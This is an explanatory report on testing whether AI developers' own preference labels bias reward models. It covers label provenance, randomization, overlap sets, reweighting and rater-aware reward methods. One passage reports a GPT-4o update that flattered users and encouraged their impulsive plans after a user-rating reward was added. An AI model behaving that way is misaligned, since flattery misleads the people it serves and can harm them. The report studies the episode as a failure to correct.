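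In PRISM, a group of 100 men tended to pick a model that suited the whole US sample less well than one picked by 100 representative people. A group of 100 white people picked a model that suited the whole sample slightly better, if anything, but suited participants who weren't white less well. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others disliked. An AI company's researchers are also a small and unusual group, though PRISM doesn't show which models they would have picked.

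In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among the four or fewer models on screen. The ranking also depended on where people lived. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. A reward model can therefore disagree with a large part of the population whether or not its developers' taste influenced it, so a test for developer taste needs to compare groups as well as averages. Imai and colleagues found that a model trained on PRISM or Community Alignment tended to fit the choices of underrepresented education groups less well than it fit participants' choices on average.

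Kirk and colleagues also found that people gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to responses with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". This adds to the evidence that many people dislike a habit developers have reasons to want. However, these and other stylistic features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

People can only choose from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers that reflected different values. One answer might emphasize religion and tradition, while another might emphasize reason and social change. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same questions in English. Nearly all of the models' answers leaned toward secular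 values and self-expression, and only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

This pattern could reflect a taste that AI developers share, but the study didn't survey them. The models came from many companies, so one team's labels can't explain it, though shared training data or a similar outlook across the industry could.

The lean can also persist without researchers contributing to it. When the models wrote four answers to the same question, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. A rater who always preferred such answers could express that preference on 150 questions out of 1,000. On the other 850, her choices could train the reward model only on her other preferences. Asking one model to write four answers with "diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Training methods that had worked poorly at moving a model toward traditional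 values then worked much better.

Researchers who want to know whether their own labels caused a reward model's bias should first check whether raters had any way to choose against it.

### Instructions and AI raters

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an experiment in which the same people labeled three similar sets of comparisons but were given different information. Their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 points when they also saw AI-written notes on the task, including the qualities to look for and guidelines for judging.

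That suggests instructions matter, but the evidence is weak. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, almost as much as the 0.7-point effect. The scores also measure overall performance, so they can't show whether the guidelines changed raters' taste or helped them notice mistakes.

When an AI supplies the labels, writing the criteria gives developers another way to influence them, but the result may still not match any person's taste. Gu and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings by AI models. The reward models trained on ratings by Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each predicted the other AI's choices about 91% of the time, but they predicted the second PhD researcher's choices only 53% and 46% of the time, respectively.

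The comparison isn't quite fair to the AI raters. They scored ideas on a fixed list of qualities such as novelty and feasibility, while the human raters gave a single overall rating. The reward models trained on AI ratings also received a literature review. Even so, if a model trained on AI feedback has an odd preference, it may not have come from the people who wrote the criteria.

### Two habits that OpenAI traced

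Companies can investigate their own models in ways that outsiders can't, because they have the reward signals and the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that a user-selected personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which means that a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other response.

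OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with its own reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The models also came to use the words more without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the models' own answers as training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit.

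This is good evidence that a reward caused a habit, but much weaker evidence of developer taste, because OpenAI doesn't explain whose judgments went into the reward. The company had asked for "playful use of language" in the personality's instructions, but it describes the extra reward for creatures as unintentional, and employees reported the goblins as a problem. It seems the developers wanted playfulness and training produced one particular form of it.

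In the other case, the staff's taste differed from the users', and the model followed the users'. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

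Before OpenAI launched the model, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it. A simple test for developer taste would have counted against the testers, since they objected to something users preferred. But OpenAI later decided that the testers had been right about what was good for users. What people approve of in the moment can differ from what they would want on reflection, so anyone testing for developer taste has to decide which counts as the population's preference.

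OpenAI promised to give its testers' impressions more weight and to block launches over them if necessary, even when tests with users look good. It describes the testers' work as involving "judgment and taste". Their taste can now help decide which model the public gets, even if they label no preference data.

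## Keeping the two sources of labels apart

To find out later whether its own labels shaped a reward model, a team has to take a few steps in order, most of them before labeling starts.

### Recording who gave each label

Every label needs a provenance field showing whether a researcher, contractor, crowdworker or hired expert gave it. The team should also store a coded ID for the person, the date, the version of the instructions, and whether the person had already seen someone else's answer to the same comparison. Otherwise, a rater who repeats a researcher's answer will look like an independent judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that datasets often lack detailed routing logs, which record who received each task. Without one, outsiders can't check whether the team assigned items at random.

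*CroissantMiner* (2026), a project that extracts facts about machine learning datasets from papers, has a field that marks answers chosen by a researcher, though it isn't a preference dataset. Its 22 raters gave 9,595 ratings, and a majority vote settled most answers. In some cases an extra rating arrived too late for the vote, so the lead author chose the answer. Those entries have their own code, so anyone who distrusts the lead author's choices can remove them. The code matters because the main text reports that 4.6% of answers needed a separate decision, and that figure excludes these entries.

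Most existing preference datasets lack fields for each labeler's role and ID, and privacy is one legitimate reason for caution about adding them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that predicting each labeler's answers separately can threaten labelers' anonymity when there are few of them. A team with four researchers could publish each labeler's role and keep the IDs private. Outsiders then couldn't tell whether one person gave most of the researcher labels, so the team should at least publish how many labels each researcher gave.

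### Assigning comparisons at random

Next, the team sorts the prompts into types, such as medical questions, code and recipes. Within each type, it randomly assigns each comparison to researchers, raters or both, so that a difference between the groups' labels can't be explained simply by differences between the comparisons they received.

Researchers don't have to label the same share of every type of comparison. They might label 20% of 2,000 medical comparisons and 2% of 8,000 recipe comparisons because they care more about the medical ones. But researchers and paid raters both need to label some comparisons of every type, and the comparisons need to be assigned at random within each type.

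Researchers often label early in a project, when the model is weaker and the instructions are still changing, so a difference between their labels and raters' labels may reflect when the labels were made rather than who made them. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to send out for labeling and chose "what seemed best at the time". Because they also worried that raters' standards would drift, they included comparisons between their supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Raters' preference between the two stayed fairly constant. A team could have its researchers label some repeated comparisons like these too.

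### Building an overlap set

At least two researchers and two raters should label each comparison in the overlap set, so the team can calculate the gap between the groups. Everyone should label alone, before any discussion or feedback.

In a detailed table, Stiennon and colleagues report 68.6% agreement between two raters on the pairs where researchers seemed to agree with raters more often than with each other. With that rate, the gap formula gives −0.14, which is more than two standard errors below zero, although the true gap can't be negative. This is probably because the three rates come from different items or because some of the people had discussed the comparisons with each other.

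The size of the overlap set depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. Suppose it wants to know whether researchers and raters choose concise answers equally often. The number of independent comparisons it needs from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 50% from 60%, the team needs 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or just under 400 comparisons per group. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560, and telling 50% from 70% takes only about 90. These numbers apply to each prompt type that the team wants to check separately.

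The team needs fewer items if both groups label the same ones, because some items are easy for everyone and give no information about the difference between the groups. If a researcher and a rater pick different answers on 27% of items, as in Stiennon and colleagues' training data, about 210 items are enough to distinguish a rate of 50% in one group from 60% in the other.

It may need many more if a few people do all the labeling. Suppose any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.02 because of that person's taste. Each person then contributes at most the equivalent of 50 independent labels (1/0.02), however many comparisons she labels, so five researchers contribute at most 250. Twenty people labeling 31 comparisons each would reach the required number. This limit applies only if the team wants to learn about researchers in general. If the same five people gave all the researcher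 labels in the dataset, the team needs to know about their taste in particular.

### Hiding the source and matching for style

Labelers shouldn't see which model wrote an answer or hear which result the team hopes for, since labels tend to shift toward what the labeler expects. The order of the answers should be random. When researchers and paid raters label the same examples, neither group should see the other's choices.

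A researcher may still recognize her own model by its style. The team can reduce this risk by selecting pairs of answers with similar length and layout, or by having a language model rewrite both answers in one format. Rewriting can change the content, so someone outside the comparison should check that each answer still has the same meaning. The team can also ask labelers to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess right much more than half the time, they can still tell the models apart.

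Matching and rewriting don't work when style is what people are supposed to judge. A team that wants to know whether people like short answers can't make all the answers equally long, but it can estimate afterwards how much length contributed. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from the two models' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. The preference for their models over human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, but raters still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time.

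It also helps to stop people from judging their own work. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve existing summaries, then had a different rater compare each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which. The raters comparing them chose the edited version 85.6% of the time. Similarly, a researcher who built one of the models being compared should leave the evaluation to others where possible.

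### Keeping researcher labels out of the test set

If the reward model is meant to follow users, its test labels should come from users or from people who represent them. Even a modest share of researcher labels in the test set can change which model scores best. Suppose reward model A matches researchers' labels 80% of the time and raters' labels 65% of the time, while the figures for reward model B are 70% and 68%. If researchers gave 20% of the test labels, B scores higher, at 68.4% to A's 68.0%. If they gave 30%, A scores higher, at 69.5% to B's 68.6%.

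A team that has already mixed the labels can report results with and without the researchers' labels. If the two results differ, separate figures for researchers and raters are more informative than a combined figure.

All labels for a prompt should also go into the same set, either training or test. If a rater's label on an overlap comparison is in the training set and a researcher's label on the same comparison is in the test set, the model is tested on answers it was trained on. Also keeping each person's labels in one set makes the test stricter. *PEBS* trained its base reward model on data from 1,113 PRISM participants and used 278 others for testing.

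### Reweighting the labels

With a provenance field, the team can change how much each group's labels count. Suppose researchers gave 30% of the labels for one prompt type, and the team decides they should count for 5%. Each researcher label gets a weight of

0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17

and each rater label gets

0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36

During training, the loss for each comparison is multiplied by that comparison's weight. In a dataset of 1,000 labels, the 300 from researchers now have a total weight of 50, and the 700 from raters have a total weight of 950.

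In the running example, this lowers the pooled preference for the concise answer from 55% to 42.5%. The score gap changes from +0.20 to −0.30, so the reward model now scores the full answer higher.

Unequal weights make the dataset less informative. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (300 × 0.17² + 700 × 1.36²) ≈ 771

using the unrounded weights. The 1,000 labels are therefore as informative as about 771 equally weighted ones. Deleting the researchers' labels altogether would leave 700, so in this example the cost comes almost entirely from giving up most of the researchers' contribution.

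Raising the influence of a small group reduces the effective sample size far more. If researchers gave only 10 of the 1,000 labels and should count for 20%, each of their labels gets a weight of 20 and the effective sample size falls to about 215. One careless click by a researcher would then count as much as about 25 clicks by raters. If a group labeled nothing in a prompt type, weighting can't represent its judgments there, which is another reason to give both groups some prompts of each type.

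Reweighting can't tell the team what share researchers should have, which depends on whose preferences the labels are meant to represent.

### Reward models that take account of the rater

Instead of weighting labels, engineers can change the model that explains them. The main options require different data:

| Method | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Group term in the reward | A provenance field, and both groups on each prompt type | The groups labeled different items, or people within a group disagree |
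| Dawid-Skene reliability | Rater IDs and several labels per comparison | The question has no single right answer |
| Per-rater shrinkage | Rater IDs and at least five numerical scores per person | The data are choices between two answers |
| Distribution of preference strengths | Ordinary comparisons | People want opposite things |
| Set of reward models | Several votes per comparison | The voters don't represent the target population |

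The most direct option is to add a **group term**, an adjustment that applies only to researchers' labels. The model predicts a rater's choice from the score gap Δr and a researcher's choice from Δr + Δd, where Δd is the extra gap due to the researchers' taste. In the running example, Δr is −0.41 and Δd is about 2.6. Engineers then train the policy using only r. The adjustment has to depend on the answer, because a constant would cancel out of the gap. Engineers can also penalize large adjustments, so that researchers' labels still help the model learn what both groups agree on, such as that invented links are bad.

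A simpler version gives each rater a reliability number that multiplies the score gap. If two answers' scores differ by one, a rater with a reliability of 1 picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a rater with 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This describes hurried raters well, but it can't describe a rater who agrees with the others about accuracy but not about length. Liu and colleagues review models that address this by letting reliability vary with the type of prompt or by including information about the rater. They argue the main difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's.

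The **Dawid-Skene** method, from 1979, assumes that each comparison has one true answer and estimates how reliable each rater is. It starts with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote, and calculates how often each rater matches them. It then updates the answers, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

The method works well when there is a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated labelers sorting products into categories. With five labels per product, the method found the right category 94.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote. Two of the twelve simulated labelers were wrong more often than right, and the method could count their votes as evidence against the categories they chose. When mediocre labelers replaced those two,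 the method's lead over the majority vote fell to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

The same feature is dangerous when people disagree about taste. In the simplest version with two options, a vote from a rater with estimated accuracy a changes the log-odds by log[a/(1 − a)]. That is +2.2 for a rater with 90% accuracy, zero for one with 50%, and −2.2 for one with 10%. A rater who consistently holds a minority view can therefore get a negative weight, so her vote counts for the answer she rejected.

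If a dataset contained only comparisons between concise and full answers, the method couldn't be used to determine which group was reliable. The labels would be equally consistent with researchers being 90% accurate and raters 40%, or researchers 10% and raters 60%. Which solution the method produced would depend on its starting guess.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this approach to 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters in MultiPref and gave contested comparisons less weight in training. If the raters are equally reliable, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, a Llama model's win rate rose from 43.7% with ordinary direct preference optimization to 46.6%. A Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though the model improved on another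 test.

The method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% with a simple vote, and dropped them from training. Huang and colleagues think this removes noise. But those comparisons could include real disagreements between experts and crowdworkers, and a win rate from a general benchmark can't show whether the model still serves people in the minority.

They also tried the method on HelpSteer2, which has no rater IDs, by treating all the labels at the same position in each list as if they came from one person. They found differences between the positions and some large improvements in win rates. Still, many people share each position, so this approach can't measure how reliable any one of them is and is a poor substitute for recording IDs.

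**Per-rater shrinkage.** People use rating scales differently, and one person's 60 may be another's 80. *PEBS* estimates two numbers for each person: an offset for how high she rates in general, and a slope for how much her rating rises when the reward model's score does. It then moves each estimate toward the average for everyone. The person's own estimate gets a weight of

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much people really differ and V is the uncertainty in her estimate. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between her own estimate and the average.

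For 1,394 people in PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting their scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the error fell by 9.66%. The method began to help once a person had given five ratings, and it made predictions worse for about 28% of people. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which account for some people giving higher marks than others and helped even when the reward model's scores were scrambled.

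Correcting for each person's offset and slope helps little with researcher labels in a preference dataset, because an offset cancels out when someone chooses between two answers and a positive slope can't reverse their order. The model therefore ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction. On MultiPref, which records preferences on an ordered scale, the gain was 0.5%, although a formula that had been accurate on other datasets predicted 18%. Shrinkage also makes people with few ratings look most like the average, so it could hide the taste of a researcher who labels only occasionally. A team that wanted to detect that taste could shrink researchers toward the average researcher instead.

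**A distribution of preference strengths.** MixDPO, Imai and colleagues' method, assumes that people rank answers the same way but differ in how strongly they feel. It learns the distribution of strengths while training the policy, and it needs neither IDs nor groups. This suits the earlier example of three answers that researchers ranked firmly and raters liked equally. The pooled labels fit a mixture in which half have a strength of two and half a strength of zero.

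Imai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic's data with two small language models. They report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance for one model, Pythia-2.8B, and the largest gains where preferences seemed to vary most. On PRISM, the average across demographic groups also improved. But strength is always positive in this method, so it can't represent opposite preferences, such as researchers preferring concise answers and raters preferring full ones.

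In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models whose weighted votes match the split in people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. The first model learns from people's vote shares, and each later model learns from the remaining errors.

They tried sets of eight models on four datasets:

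| Dataset | Comparisons | Average votes per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10, from AI models |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.56 |

Sets of two to four models were enough to match the votes better than any single model could, and the improvement tapered off at around six models. However, the comparison favors the sets because it doesn't use predicted probabilities and counts a single model as voting entirely for the answer it scores higher. When the votes split 60–40, that gives a squared error of at least 0.16, even though an ordinary reward model that predicts a 60% chance would have no error if its prediction were used.

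The sets can't be used to identify the groups, and they reflect whatever mixture of people voted. If researchers cast 30% of the votes, the set will match a population that is 30% researchers. To avoid this, a team would first have to use the provenance field to find those votes and remove or reweight them.

### Filtering raters by agreement

Some teams try to avoid the problem by keeping only raters who agree with the researchers. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this on data they had already collected, the reward model didn't become more accurate.

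This suggests that the weaker raters' labels still contained useful information. A filter may also have had little noise left to remove, since the largest reward model already agreed with researchers 78.0% of the time on one set of comparisons, about as often as individual raters did.

The project had already screened its raters for agreement, so the filter only chose among raters who had passed. The result therefore doesn't show that selecting raters by agreement is harmless or pointless, and a project that let anyone label might benefit from such a filter. The paper also gives no figures for this test, and the result could depend on whose labels were used to measure accuracy. If the test set still included the dropped raters' labels, the filtered model would be at a disadvantage, while a test against researchers' labels would favor it.

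Accuracy also cannot show whether filtering changed which kinds of responses the model scores highly. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found signs of such a change when they filtered comparisons instead of people. They took four sets of 2,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a range of agreement levels, and a random sample. The reward model trained on the range of levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst.

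The researchers also measured how closely each model's scores followed experts' ratings of news summaries, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The high-agreement model scored 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.51 for relevance, while the model trained on the spread scored 0.35 and 0.74. Removing contested comparisons apparently shifted the model's scoring toward factual consistency and away from relevance, though the study had only one small training set of each kind.

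Filtering raters by how often they agree with each other can remove a viewpoint along with careless work. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that standard agreement measures reward teams for eliminating raters who differ. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets on the quality of arguments, found three whose creators had excluded labelers for being inconsistent with the others. Hiring more raters won't necessarily end the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites earlier work on language inference in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

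A better approach is to find out why people disagree before removing anyone. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, labelers reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, differences of interpretation and answers that didn't conflict. Their original answers were identical for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors and set aside the false conflicts, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. A team could do the same with its overlap set, as long as it hides who is a researcher, since raters may otherwise defer to the researchers. It should also keep the original labels.

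### When researchers know best

Researchers may well be the best judges available for some items, such as code with a subtle security hole or an answer with a convincing but invented citation. If so, throwing away their labels would make the model worse. The team can keep those labels and still mark them as researcher labels on hard items, with a reason and, where possible, a source.

The team should decide which items are hard before researchers label them, for instance by choosing items where raters split or reported low confidence. If researchers can call an item hard after seeing the raters' answers, they may end up overruling raters wherever the two groups disagree.

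It can then send a random sample of these items to experts outside the project who don't know what the researchers or raters chose. Suppose two experts each label 100 items. If they agree with each other 85% of the time, with the researchers 83% of the time and with the raters 65% of the time, the researchers' labels are probably worth keeping. If they agree with the researchers only 66% of the time, the researchers do no better than the raters. With 100 items, each of these rates has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the test can detect only large differences. At 15 minutes an item, the two experts would need 50 hours in total, which would cost $2,500 at the median advertised rate of $50 an hour.

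Experts don't always confirm researchers' labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) mentions an earlier study of hate speech in which the authors, amateurs and experts agreed only 14% of the time. Most often, the authors had identified hate speech where the other labelers had not. The authors may have noticed something the others missed, or their expectations may have influenced their labels.

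If the experts also disagree with one another, the item may be hard because people want different things. The team should then use the researchers' answers only for facts the researchers can support, and get preferences from people in the target population.
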